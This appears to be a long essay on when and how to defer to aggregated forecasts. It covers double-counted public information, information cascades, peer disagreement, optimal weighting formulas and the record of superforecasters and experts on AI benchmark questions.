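Forecasters who see the same public information each count it once, so their average counts it many times. Suppose a published trend points to a score of 50, the true score is 80, and each of several hundred forecasters also has a private clue that is noisy but right on average. If each forecaster reasonably gives the trend and their own clue equal weight, their average forecast will be about 65. Someone who could see all the clues would forecast almost 80, because the trend would be only one piece of evidence among hundreds.

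*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) proposes also asking people to estimate the average of the others' forecasts. In the example, people don't know others' clues, so they expect those clues to match their own forecast on average. They therefore expect the others' average forecast to be halfway between the trend and their own forecast, and the mean of these guesses is 57.5. The actual average, 65, is higher because private clues pull it up, so it should be corrected upward. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) uses the formula 3f̄ − 2ḡ, where f̄ is the average forecast and ḡ is the average guess of others' average forecast. Here that gives 195 − 115 = 80.

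The correction is exact only because the forecasters split their weight equally. If they gave their private clues a quarter of the weight, the plain average would be 57.5 and the formula would give about 69. The correction also requires a question that forecasting sites don't usually ask, so a researcher looking at an ordinary median can't tell how much of it comes from counting the same public trend three hundred times.

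Seeing other people's forecasts can make an aggregate less accurate. In *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, Da and Huang studied Estimize, a website where users forecast company earnings, and tracked how much public information each user viewed before forecasting. Users who viewed more gave less weight to what they knew privately, which made their own forecasts more accurate but the site's consensus less accurate. Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019) reports that the data covered 2,516 users and 2,147 earnings releases, and that by October 2015 Estimize had stopped showing users other people's estimates before they posted their own.

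Forecasters can also share an error without sharing information, by choosing the same reference class. If most of a crowd treats AI as one more new technology, their forecasts will all be based on how earlier technologies spread, and averaging them cannot reveal that the comparison was wrong. The same is true of a group of AI researchers who all treat AI as a new species. Training people in the same forecasting methods may make each of them more accurate while making their mistakes more alike.

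Old forecasts also produce a shared error. Following the news takes effort, and the base rate is usually right, so many people forecast once and never update. Suppose 200 of a question's 300 forecasts were made before a strong new model came out, and the 100 made afterward are all higher. The unweighted median is then at about the 75th percentile of the old forecasts, so it is still a forecast made without knowledge of the new model. Sites that give old forecasts less weight reduce this error.

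### What the evidence supports

The philosopher Thomas Kelly rejects the equal weight view, on which two equally reliable people who disagree should both move to the midpoint between their opinions. In an example from his *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011), two people have the same evidence about a hypothesis. One gives it a probability of 0.2, which is what the evidence supports, and the other misreads the evidence and says 0.8. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. Kelly finds it implausible that they should move equally far when only one of them made a mistake. Worse, if the evidence supports 0.3 and two people misread it as supporting 0.7 and 0.9, the view implies that 0.8 is reasonable for them.

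On Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, the right belief depends on both the original evidence and what other people concluded from it. Other people's opinions typically count for something, though they can count for practically nothing when their answer is absurd, like the $450 restaurant share. A mathematician who has correctly proved a conjecture should still become less sure if colleagues, consulted independently, all reject the proof. The opinions of enough independent peers can outweigh almost any evidence one has examined oneself.

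The value of an aggregate depends on how independent its forecasters are. Kelly cites G. A. Cohen's observation that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation mostly accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth that most of their Harvard-trained contemporaries rejected. Students tended to believe what their teachers had taught them, so the number of philosophers on each side is little evidence beyond the teachers' views. Kelly also credits Hartry Field with the point that two people certain to respond to evidence in the same way count as one piece of evidence, even if they have never met. This corresponds to a correlation of 1 in the variance formula, where the average of a hundred forecasts has the same variance as a single forecast.

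Kelly also answers Elga's argument against favouring yourself in every disagreement. Kelly agrees that such a policy is absurd, but denies that the total evidence view requires it, since the evidence will sometimes favour the other person. It can also be reasonable to stop regarding someone as a peer because of how they argue. In Kelly's example, you consider a fellow student your equal after the first seminar, but over the term the student keeps defending weak arguments and answering objections badly. Larsen judges superforecasters in a similar way.

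Kelly's position is hard to apply, because dogmatically missing the force of good replies can feel just like hearing bad ones. Christensen's principle of setting aside the disputed reasoning guards against that danger. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen argues that philosophers who would stand firm and those who would give ground fundamentally disagree about how to assess the other side. They haven't resolved this question. *From Independence to Conciliationism: An Obituary* attacks the principle, while Stewart Cohen's *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* replies to Kelly directly.

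On Kelly's view, how much a researcher should defer depends on the question. If errors in a benchmark's answer key cap the score at 85%, the researcher can check this, and hundreds of forecasts above 85% should hardly matter. But there is little evidence anyone can examine on whether AI will double economic growth by 2040, so other people's opinions should count for more.

### Whether anyone gains from being right

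Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) suggests another way to decide when to trust a crowd, by looking at its incentives. The first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, retells a joke about an economist who refuses to believe in a $20 bill on the pavement because somebody would have picked it up already. His doubt would be silly on a quiet street, but it would make sense if the bill had been lying on the floor of Grand Central Station for hours.

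Yudkowsky's example of a crowd to trust is the stock market's short-term pricing of large companies relative to each other. Firms pay very able people to find pricing errors and quickly learn whether they succeeded. Thousands of traders can act independently, and anyone who spots a 1% error can make a fortune by trading on it, which also corrects the price. Yudkowsky doesn't claim he can beat the market, and he accepts its estimates.

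Yudkowsky believed, from reading economics blogs, that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money and costing the country trillions of dollars. The Bank's governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, and no outsider could profit by correcting the policy. This meant that a mistake could last, though it didn't prove the Bank had made one. Yudkowsky was therefore willing to trust the arguments of the Bank's critics.

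Many forecasts of AI offer little reward for correcting errors. A survey respondent gains little from being right and may never learn the outcome. On a forecasting site, someone who spots a large error can move the median of 300 forecasts by about one place. Markets do better, but only where traders can bet enough to make it worthwhile. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, the prediction market PredictIt gave Hillary Clinton a 60% chance of winning while Betfair gave her 80%. PredictIt's fees and its $850 limit on each contract meant that hardly anyone could profit by closing the gap. Questions that resolve in 2050 are the worst case, because a forecaster may wait decades for any reward.

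A crowd with poor incentives can still be right, and its critic may be wrong. Yudkowsky wrote that Japan's real GDP had been falling and then grew by 2.3% after the Bank changed its policy in 2013. Matthew Barnett's *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023) checked the official figures and found that real GDP had not been falling, apart from the Great Recession, and that it grew by about 2.0% in 2013 with no clear change in the trend. Barnett argues that Yudkowsky's evidence for having known better doesn't hold up, though he doesn't say that creating more money was a mistake. Yudkowsky's chapter also mentions a friend who won money by betting that AI would improve faster on certain measures than Yudkowsky expected. Poor incentives are a reason to examine an aggregate's errors for oneself, but they don't show which way it is wrong.

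### How far to move away from the crowd

The commenter who replied to Larsen's post in most detail accepted superforecasters' poor benchmark record as evidence against them. The commenter would start from superforecasters' predictions and revise them toward those of AI experts who had been more accurate. But Larsen had not shown how large the revision should be, and the commenter wanted someone to calculate it, since an expert who beats superforecasters on some hard questions may still be wrong about others.

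Suppose, for example, that a researcher starts by assuming, from the geopolitical tournaments, that the crowd's error variance is 1 and their own is 3. If the errors are independent, the crowd gets 75% of the weight. Ten benchmark questions then resolve, with average squared errors of 4 for the crowd and 1 for the researcher. If the researcher gives the starting assumption as much weight as 20 questions, the crowd's estimated variance becomes (20 × 1 + 10 × 4)/30 = 2 and the researcher's becomes (20 × 3 + 10 × 1)/30 = 2.3. The crowd's weight falls to 54%.

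Results on ten benchmarks in the same year are correlated. If AI improves faster than the crowd expected, most of the scores will exceed the crowd's forecasts. The ten results might provide only as much evidence as three independent ones, just as a hundred forecasters with correlated errors can provide only as much as two independent forecasters.

| Weight left on the crowd | Starting assumption worth 20 questions | Starting assumption worth 5 questions |
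|---|---|---|
| Ten results count as ten | 54% | 36% |
| Ten results count as three | 66% | 51% |

The researcher did far better than the crowd on the ten questions combined, yet the crowd still gets at least a third of the weight. Most of the disagreement is about how much a forecasting record on geopolitics reveals about AI, and Larsen thinks it reveals very little.

A researcher would be right to give the crowd's forecast almost no weight if it were just the researcher's own forecast plus extra mistakes, so that the crowd knew nothing the researcher didn't. Being more accurate than the crowd is not enough. Larsen's description of superforecasters as smart people who know little about AI makes that condition plausible for technical questions. A consistent bias is a weaker reason to ignore the crowd, because it can be corrected. If a crowd's forecasts are always about 20 points too low,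 adding 20 points makes them useful for as long as the bias lasts.

The same commenter thought Larsen was reasoning in a circle by using personal views about AI to dismiss people who disagree with those views. Larsen replied that the quality of someone's arguments is a legitimate reason to defer to them, and that one has to judge that quality for oneself. Larsen admitted to bootstrapping in that sense, but only in answering one of the four possible reasons for deferring. Larsen also had not meant that detailed arguments make base rates useless, since the dispute is mostly about which base rate fits AI. This defence is fair but partial. The objection doesn't apply to the benchmark record, which anyone can check without sharing Larsen's views, but it does apply to the impression that superforecasters argue badly and to the choice to compare AI to a new species.

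The commenter also warned against giving one's own view more weight because a subject has no clear experts. If nobody can check claims in a field, that weakens the researcher's claims along with everyone else's. The earlier calculation supports this warning. The crowd provided less information than two independent forecasters would, yet a researcher as accurate as one of its members, with errors unrelated to the crowd's, should still give it 62% of the weight. Larsen also worried that a community whose members all defer to each other stops producing new ideas, but that is more a reason to share one's own view than to believe it.

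Another commenter placed forecasting questions on a spectrum from chess, where nobody would consult superforecasters, to geopolitics, where few AI researchers could beat them. Larsen's argument is most convincing near the chess end, on questions such as what the next model will score, because researchers have technical knowledge that most forecasters lack and can check the results every few months. It is much weaker on how quickly companies will adopt AI or whether governments will restrict it, because those questions depend on law, business and politics as well as technology, and no group has a verified record across all four.

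## The case for keeping two forecasts, one's own and a combined one

Larsen's worry about communities where everyone defers is compatible with Lewis's advice to adopt the consensus, as long as people keep two forecasts. The researcher in the benchmark example can tell colleagues that the score will reach 80% and still plan next year's tests around 70%. The 80% is the researcher's independent impression, or what Lewis called credence by one's own lights, and the 70% is an all-things-considered view.

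*Independent impressions* (MichaelA, 2021) recommends that people track their own impression separately from their all-things-considered view, feel free to state the impression even when better-informed people disagree, and make clear which of the two they are stating. They should base their decisions on the all-things-considered view. For example, MichaelA has the impression that an unrecoverable dystopia may be more likely than human extinction. Few people who have thought hard about such risks agree, so MichaelA gives the idea less weight when choosing what to work on, but still mentions it because a community that hears only its consensus may become too certain and too uniform.

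### What forecasters report

Forecasts of when AI will reach some advanced level are often called timelines. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that few people who state a timeline have worked one out, and that most of what the community believes comes from perhaps ten people. Clarke asked people to say where their number came from, for example that they spent half an hour putting their own numbers into someone else's model, or that they follow Ajeya Cotra.

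Some forecasters now keep something like two forecasts. In March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Broad Timelines* that lasting disagreement among experts calls for a wide spread of possible dates. In a comment on that essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He said he had kept these figures closer to a view without deference to avoid deference cascades. Deferring would make the distribution a little wider and its median later, but it would also raise the probability of very early dates.

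The AI Futures Project also publishes its model's predictions separately from its members' beliefs. In its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance that AI would be able to replace a leading company's human programmers by January 2030, and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Eli Lifland had made a similar adjustment to the group's earlier model, whose median for a comparable milestone was December 2028. Lifland said 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, and now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth. Such adjustments come mostly from forecasters' doubts about their models, so a forecaster's independent impression can differ from the model's output even before the forecaster defers to anyone else.

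### How a cascade starts

An information cascade begins when people reasonably ignore their private information because other people's earlier choices seem to outweigh it. Suppose forecasters are answering a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely at the start. Each has a private clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time. They answer aloud in turn, so each hears the earlier answers.

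1. Ana's clue points to yes. She is 70% confident and announces yes.
2. Ben's clue also points to yes. Each clue multiplies the odds by 7/3, so he is 84% confident and announces yes. (If his clue had pointed to no, the two would have cancelled out, and we can assume he would have followed his own.)
3. Chloe's clue points to no. She can tell that Ana and Ben both had yes clues, and hers cancels only one of them. She is therefore 70% confident in yes and announces it.
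4. Dev learns nothing from Chloe, who would have announced yes whatever her clue. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

Nobody has made a mistake, but the group has stopped learning after two clues. There is a 9% chance that the first two clues are both wrong and a 49% chance that they are both right. Otherwise they cancel out and the next two people start again. The group settles on the wrong answer 9 times out of 58, or about 16%, however many people join. If a hundred people had written down their clues and taken a majority vote, they would have been wrong less than one time in ten thousand. In a cascade, the hundred are about as reliable as a majority vote of five people who haven't heard each other.

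The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested this with urns and coloured balls. Participants drew a ball in private, then announced which of two urns they thought it came from. Cascades formed in 41 of 56 rounds, and some of them led to the wrong urn. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) review thirty years of theory in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. They conclude that cascades can block learning completely, but that mass behaviour can be fragile. In the example, a single public clue that points to no and is as strong as one private clue is enough to make the next person's announcement informative again.

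Forecasting sites collect probabilities, which carry more information than a yes or a no. If Chloe had announced 70% instead of yes, Dev could have worked out that her clue pointed to no. But he would need to know how much each person's number already reflected the earlier ones. If all four clues point to yes, and everyone from Chloe onward treats each earlier number as a separate judgment, the four announcements are 70%, 84%, 97% and 99.9%, when the evidence supports 70%, 84%, 93% and 97%. Clarke worried about this kind of overconfidence. If everyone reported the 70% that their own clue supports, anyone could count the clues correctly.

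### A hundred forecasts from a few people

Copying can also make an average less accurate. Suppose ten of a hundred forecasters make their own forecasts, with independent and equally large errors, and the other ninety each copy one of the ten. Fifty copy the best-known forecaster, 24 copy the next best known, and two copy each of the remaining eight. The average of the hundred forecasts is then only as accurate as the average of about three independent ones. The median is even less accurate. It equals the best-known forecaster's number, because 51 people gave it. Averaging only the ten original forecasts would have kept the accuracy of ten independent ones.

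*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports a survey of 91 users of two online forums, who named the people they deferred to most. They named themselves and Cotra most often, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. Clarke grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views rest on similar assumptions or arguments. Respondents chose to take part, and some may have named themselves because it is flattering to have one's own view, so the survey can't establish how many independent opinions there were. It does suggest that deference was concentrated on a few people.

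Evan Gaensbauer, commenting on Clarke's earlier post, described following one such chain in 2018. More than a dozen people had told Gaensbauer that AI would soon reach a certain milestone. They believed it because clever people they trusted did, and some of those people had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. Deferring to him was reasonable, but the dozen reports added very little evidence beyond his opinion, and almost none of the people could explain it.

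### How much weight to give each forecast

A researcher who has an independent impression and an aggregate still has to combine them. Let o be the typical error of their own forecast, c the typical error of the crowd's, and r the correlation between the two errors. If the researcher gives their own forecast a weight of w and the crowd's 1 − w, the error variance of the combination is

w²o² + (1 − w)²c² + 2w(1 − w)·r·o·c

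This assumes that neither forecast is consistently too high or too low. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

w = (c² − r·o·c) / (o² + c² − 2r·o·c)

If r is zero, this reduces to the rule for independent errors that Bednarik and Schultze used. The table applies it to a researcher's forecast of 80 and a crowd's forecast of 60.

| Own typical error (o) | Crowd's typical error (c) | Correlation (r) | Best weight on own forecast | Combined forecast |
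|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 66.2 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 62.9 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 60 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 77.1 |

In the second row, the numerator is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and the denominator is 2.25 + 1 − 1.5 = 1.75, which gives 0.14. In the third row, the formula gives −0.04, which would mean moving slightly past the crowd, away from the researcher's own forecast. Nobody knows r well enough to justify that, so full deference is sensible. The researcher's forecast becomes useless once r reaches c/o, which is 0.67 here.

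A researcher who is less accurate than the crowd can still improve a combined forecast, especially if their errors are uncorrelated with the crowd's. If the researcher's typical error is 1.5 times the crowd's and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, including the researcher's forecast reduces the typical error by less than 2% compared with the crowd alone. If the errors are uncorrelated, the reduction is 17%.

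The formula also shows how much a wrong guess about which forecast is better can increase the error. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and the two forecasts have typical errors of 1 and 1.5, but the researcher doesn't know which is which. Giving a weight of 0.86 to the better forecast produces a typical error of 0.98, while giving that weight to the worse one produces 1.36. Equal weights produce 1.09 either way, so they are the safer choice.

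### Combining probabilities and dates

Averaging forecasts directly works well for test scores but less well for quantities that grow exponentially. If a researcher expects a time horizon of 48 hours and the crowd expects 12, averaging the logarithms, which gives 24 hours, makes more sense than taking the midpoint, which is 30.

Forecasters often combine probabilities by averaging their log-odds. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), so 70% becomes 2.33 and 20% becomes 0.25. Their natural logarithms are 0.85 and −1.39, which average to −0.27, or about 43% when converted back to a probability. A plain average gives 45%, so the method hardly matters here, but it matters much more for unlikely events. If one person says 50% and another says 1%, the plain average is 25.5% and the log-odds average is 9%. On a log-odds scale, moving from 1% to 2% is as large a change as moving from 50% to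 67%.

Another rule suits people who hold separate evidence. A commenter on Clarke's post described a model that multiplies one's own odds by the other person's. For forecasts of 70% and 20%, this gives odds of 0.58, or 37%. But the rule assumes that both people started from 50%. If they started from a base rate of 30%, the product has to be divided by the odds of the base rate, which gives 58%. The result is higher because the person at 70% had moved a long way up on their evidence, while the person at 20% had moved only a little way down. One can't tell from the two forecasts alone which answer is right, so it helps to ask people what probability they started from.

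Dates need more care, because averaging two medians can produce a year that neither forecaster thinks likely. If one expects a milestone around 2029 and the other around 2045, the midpoint is 2037. A mixture instead averages the probabilities they give to each year, so it keeps both possibilities. Ord thinks one could do a lot worse than mixing the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, three experts with very different medians. Adding other people's distributions can also raise the chance of very early dates while pushing the median later, which fits what Greenblatt reported.

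### Counting the same evidence twice

These calculations count the researcher's forecast twice if the crowd's forecast already includes it. Suppose a panel of ten, including the researcher, has an average forecast of 62, and the researcher's own forecast is 80. The other nine average 60, and that is the number to combine with 80. On a site with hundreds of forecasters, removing one forecast barely changes the crowd's forecast.

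A published forecast is harder to remove from the aggregate because other forecasters may have moved toward it. Suppose the crowd would have said 55 but moved to 60 after reading the researcher's forecast of 80. Averaging 80 and 60 gives 70, while averaging 80 and the original 55 gives 67.5. If the site keeps a history, the median from just before the post is the simplest substitute for the crowd's independent forecast. Otherwise, the researcher can treat the influence as a higher correlation between the two errors (r) and give their own forecast less weight if its error is larger than the crowd's.

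In the AI Futures Project's update, Kokotajlo openly deferred to other forecasters when estimating how fast AI's effect on programmers' speed is growing. A correction to one company's staff surveys suggested that the speed-up, minus one, was doubling about every 3.5 months. His median was 5 months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the doubling time was longer. A reader who then averaged all three people's estimates would count Lifland's and Greenblatt's opinions more than once. In a made-up example, three people would estimate 3, 6 and 6 months on their own, but the first moves to 4.5 out of respect for the others. The reader's average is then 5.5 months, while the average of their own views is 5. Because Kokotajlo said that he had deferred and why, a careful reader can allow for it.

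One person's methods can also share that person's biases. Kokotajlo extrapolated programmers' speed, company revenue and time horizons separately, and became somewhat more confident when all three gave nearly the same date. But he had chosen the parameters for all three. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously chosen parameters that favored their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Agreement among his three methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three people would be.

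### Correcting a known bias first

The weighting formula assumes unbiased forecasts, so a researcher should correct any consistent bias before choosing a weight. Suppose a crowd's benchmark forecasts have been 12 points too low on average, with a spread of 5 points. The crowd's typical miss is the square root of 12² + 5², or 13 points. A researcher whose typical miss is 10 points, with errors independent of the crowd's, would give their own forecast 63% of the weight. Adding 12 points to the crowd's forecast reduces its typical miss to 5 points, and the best weight on the researcher's own forecast falls to 20%.

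It isn't always clear whether to correct a combined forecast up or down. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a report from the LEAP survey, says benchmark results had outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations, which suggests adding points to the combined forecast. But in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of coding tasks, was 88% and the result was 81%, so adding points would have made the forecast worse. A researcher can reasonably correct for part of the average past error, and for more of it on questions that closely resemble the ones where the crowd went wrong.

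### Keeping the two numbers apart

Keeping two forecasts requires people to know what they would have thought without hearing other people's opinions, and they often can't tell. In a 2009 LessWrong discussion of the distinction between impressions and beliefs, the economist Robin Hanson objected that there is a range of cases in between. As *Independent impression* records, he asked whether a fact he had recently looked up in an encyclopedia, or one that somebody else vaguely remembered looking up, counted as an impression or a belief. Clarke's survey had the same difficulty, because respondents had to decide for themselves how much checking turns someone else's argument into their own. Greenblatt tries to report the two separately but also finds them hard to disentangle.

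Technical arguments make it harder to keep the two forecasts separate. Emrik, a commenter on Clarke's post, pointed out that someone who hears "AI is ten years away, for these technical reasons" may feel persuaded by the reasons when they have in fact just adopted the speaker's conclusion. The speaker may also have left out counterarguments. Emrik advised people who contribute mainly through their opinions to concentrate on technical evidence and partly ignore what others conclude. This would make their own beliefs less useful for making decisions, but the opinions they share more useful to others.

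Recording a forecast before seeing the crowd's number also helps here. Grace (2017), in *Impression track records*, proposed keeping separate records for impressions and for beliefs. People may be good at forming first judgments and bad at combining other people's, or the reverse, and a record of impressions shows directly how much weight each source deserves. Grace at first thought this was probably too much effort, since people hardly keep track records at all. A commenter added that many impressions already anticipate other people's views. For example, someone might privately think 20%, guess that a friend will say 60%, and start from 40%. Someone who does this often may build an impressive record from impressions that contain little of their own judgment.

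Even an honest record leaves the weights uncertain. Suppose a researcher's errors and the crowd's had a correlation of 0.5 across 20 resolved questions. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped, the 95% range for the true correlation runs from about 0.07 to 0.77. If the researcher's errors are 1.5 times the crowd's, the best weight on their own forecast could then be anything from 29% to zero, even if they know o and c exactly. The formula is therefore more useful for ruling out extreme weights than for finding a precise one.

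### Which number should guide decisions

A commenter called xccf objected to MichaelA's rule that decisions should follow the all-things-considered view. If everyone acts on the same combined view, they may all prepare for the most likely scenario and neglect the rest, whereas acting on their own impressions will spread the community's work across its members' views, roughly in proportion to how many hold each one. People also understand their own reasoning better than anyone else's, so someone who acts on a borrowed view may later learn that the person they borrowed it from thinks the action is useless.

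MichaelA agreed that people work better on things they understand and believe in, but did not agree that they should generally act on their own impressions, because people also differ in what they are good at. Suppose Alice thinks problem X matters most, and Bob thinks problem Y does. If each trusts the other's judgment somewhat, and Alice is much better suited to Y and Bob to X, both may prefer to work on the problem the other thinks matters most. MichaelA also argued that acting on a combined view need not lead a community to neglect less likely scenarios, because that view includes uncertainty and the community can divide its effort across the possibilities. xccf answered that dividing effort this way also requires knowing where people are already working.

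The combined view is usually the better guide for a single researcher, provided that it is a full distribution and not only a median. If a researcher gives a 25% chance to AI automating research within three years, part of their plan should allow for that even if their median is ten years away. The objection is stronger for people choosing research topics, because motivation and detailed understanding affect the quality of their work.

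### Choosing whom to defer to

A researcher who combines their own forecast with the crowd's must still choose which crowd to use. The options include a forecasting site, a panel of superforecasters, a survey of machine-learning academics and a market, and these may disagree with each other by more than the researcher disagrees with any of them. Clarke was pleased that respondents gave little weight to Metaculus and to large surveys of AI researchers, partly because many people in those surveys had given inconsistent answers and forecasting is not their job. A commenter replied that the research group Epoch had given Metaculus more weight, and Cotra less, than Clarke's respondents did. These weightings depend on a view about what makes someone good at forecasting AI.

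Choosing experts by subject tends to favor believers, because people tend to enter fields they already believe in. Emrik gave the example of string theorists, who know most about whether string theory is true but probably wouldn't have entered the field if they had doubted it. In one survey, 70% of philosophers of religion accepted or leaned toward theism, compared with 16% of all respondents. People who work on AI risk have also selected themselves, as have people who decided it wasn't worth working on.

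Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, described the opposite mistake, which he called anti-deference. If a community dislikes a critic such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, its members may treat his scepticism about AI as a reason to expect faster progress. That makes sense only if Marcus is wrong more often than chance would predict, and a community that doesn't take him seriously is unlikely to have checked whether he is.

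The choice of aggregate can matter more than the weight it gets. Suppose a researcher forecasts 80, a forecasting site 60 and an expert survey 45. If the researcher combines their own forecast with the site's, raising the weight on their own from 40% to 60% moves the combined forecast from 68 to 72. At equal weights, replacing the site with the survey moves it from 70 to 62.5. A researcher who sees both aggregates before choosing can easily find a reason to prefer the one closer to their own forecast. Committing in advance to one source, or to a fixed average of several, prevents this, though choosing the sources still takes judgment.

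## How accurate aggregates have been on AI benchmarks and near-term progress

Most of the evidence for deferring comes from geopolitics, economics and laboratory quizzes. Larsen objected that AI is different, because superforecasters have consistently underestimated progress on benchmarks. Enough questions about AI have now resolved to test both the case for deferring and Larsen's objection. Combining forecasts has still helped, but most crowds have underestimated language models. The main exception is a survey about 2025 whose respondents were mostly from the AI field.

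### The first contests, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. When the contest opened, the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was 6.9%.

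*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters expected the best AI system to score 12.7% on the MATH benchmark by June 2022, and that many thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. The best system scored 50.3%.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | about 68% |
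| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were far out in the tails of the crowd's distributions. On MATH, the crowd expected a gain of 5.8 points, and the actual gain was 43.4. But the crowd overestimated progress on the altered images.

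The crowd was also unlucky on MATH, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the question settled. The forecast would have looked much better if the deadline had been one day earlier. The timing doesn't excuse it entirely, though. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and an interest in AI, for a forecast of the best MATH score in 2026. The group gave only about a one in four chance that the score would be above 50% by then, a level reached four years early.

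When Steinhardt ran the contest again for 2023, forecasters again underestimated progress, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts underestimated it by even more. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the Metaculus crowd was among the best calibrated, along with Steinhardt's own forecasts, while the Hypermind crowd's forecasts on the same benchmarks were too low by the widest margin. That report calls the Hypermind forecasters superforecasters, but they were professionals on a paid platform, which is a looser standard than the top 2% of Tetlock's tournament. A researcher who deferred to "the crowd" in 2023 would have got quite different forecasts from the two sites.

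In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress on Metaculus, with prize money, and by June 2023, 69 of them had settled unambiguously. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked where each outcome fell within the site's forecast distribution. If the forecasts are unbiased and have the right width, a tenth of outcomes should fall below the 10th percentile, another tenth between the 10th and 20th, and so on. The 69 outcomes were spread about that evenly.

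The errors were evenly spread overall, but their direction depended on the type of question. The crowd underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of papers in various subfields. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies, although that could be chance. Anyone who looked only at the pooled result would have thought the crowd unbiased and seen no reason to adjust its benchmark forecasts.

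Prieto doubted that some of the other questions measured AI progress at all, so these results may not show that AI improved quickly on tests while its effects lagged. One set of those questions concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Another concerned the number of papers over periods of about six months, and those counts may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field.

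Prieto also scored the forecasts with a log score, where higher is better and a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the allowed range gets zero. The forecasts averaged 0.701, against 2.17 for all settled numerical questions on Metaculus. If these are natural logarithms, the forecasts typically gave the right answer about twice the probability density that an even spread would, compared with nearly nine times for the site as a whole. About 30% of the forecasts did worse than an even spread. The comparison is rough, since high scores are easier to get on questions with very wide ranges. Still, an earlier set of Metaculus AI questions, answered by top forecasters and AI safety experts, averaged 1.766 on the 11 numerical questions that had settled, so forecasts about AI don't always score low.

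Scores were no better on questions with more forecasters or shorter horizons. Each question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, which is probably already enough that adding more doesn't help. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which even a small correlation between forecasters' errors meant that the hundredth forecaster added almost nothing.

### Superforecasters and experts on the same questions

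Superforecasters and domain experts answered the same questions in the XPT, so their forecasts can be compared directly. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had settled, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

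| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Most of the tournament took place after the 50.3% result on MATH, so participants could have known how far off the Hypermind crowd's forecast had been.

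Better language models produced all four of these outcomes, so together the outcomes are weaker evidence for the experts than four independent ones would be. If they were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. If together they carry only as much information as one typical question, the ratio is about 3 to 1, which is a reason to lean toward the experts on benchmark questions without ignoring the superforecasters.

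The tournament's questions on climate technology suggest a further reason for caution. The domain experts again expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but this time they were further from the truth. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The capture of carbon dioxide from the air reached 0.01 million tonnes a year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The AI experts were a different group, and their optimism brought them closer to the truth. With only four outcomes, it is hard to tell how much of their advantage came from knowledge and how much from a general optimism that happened to suit AI.

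The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

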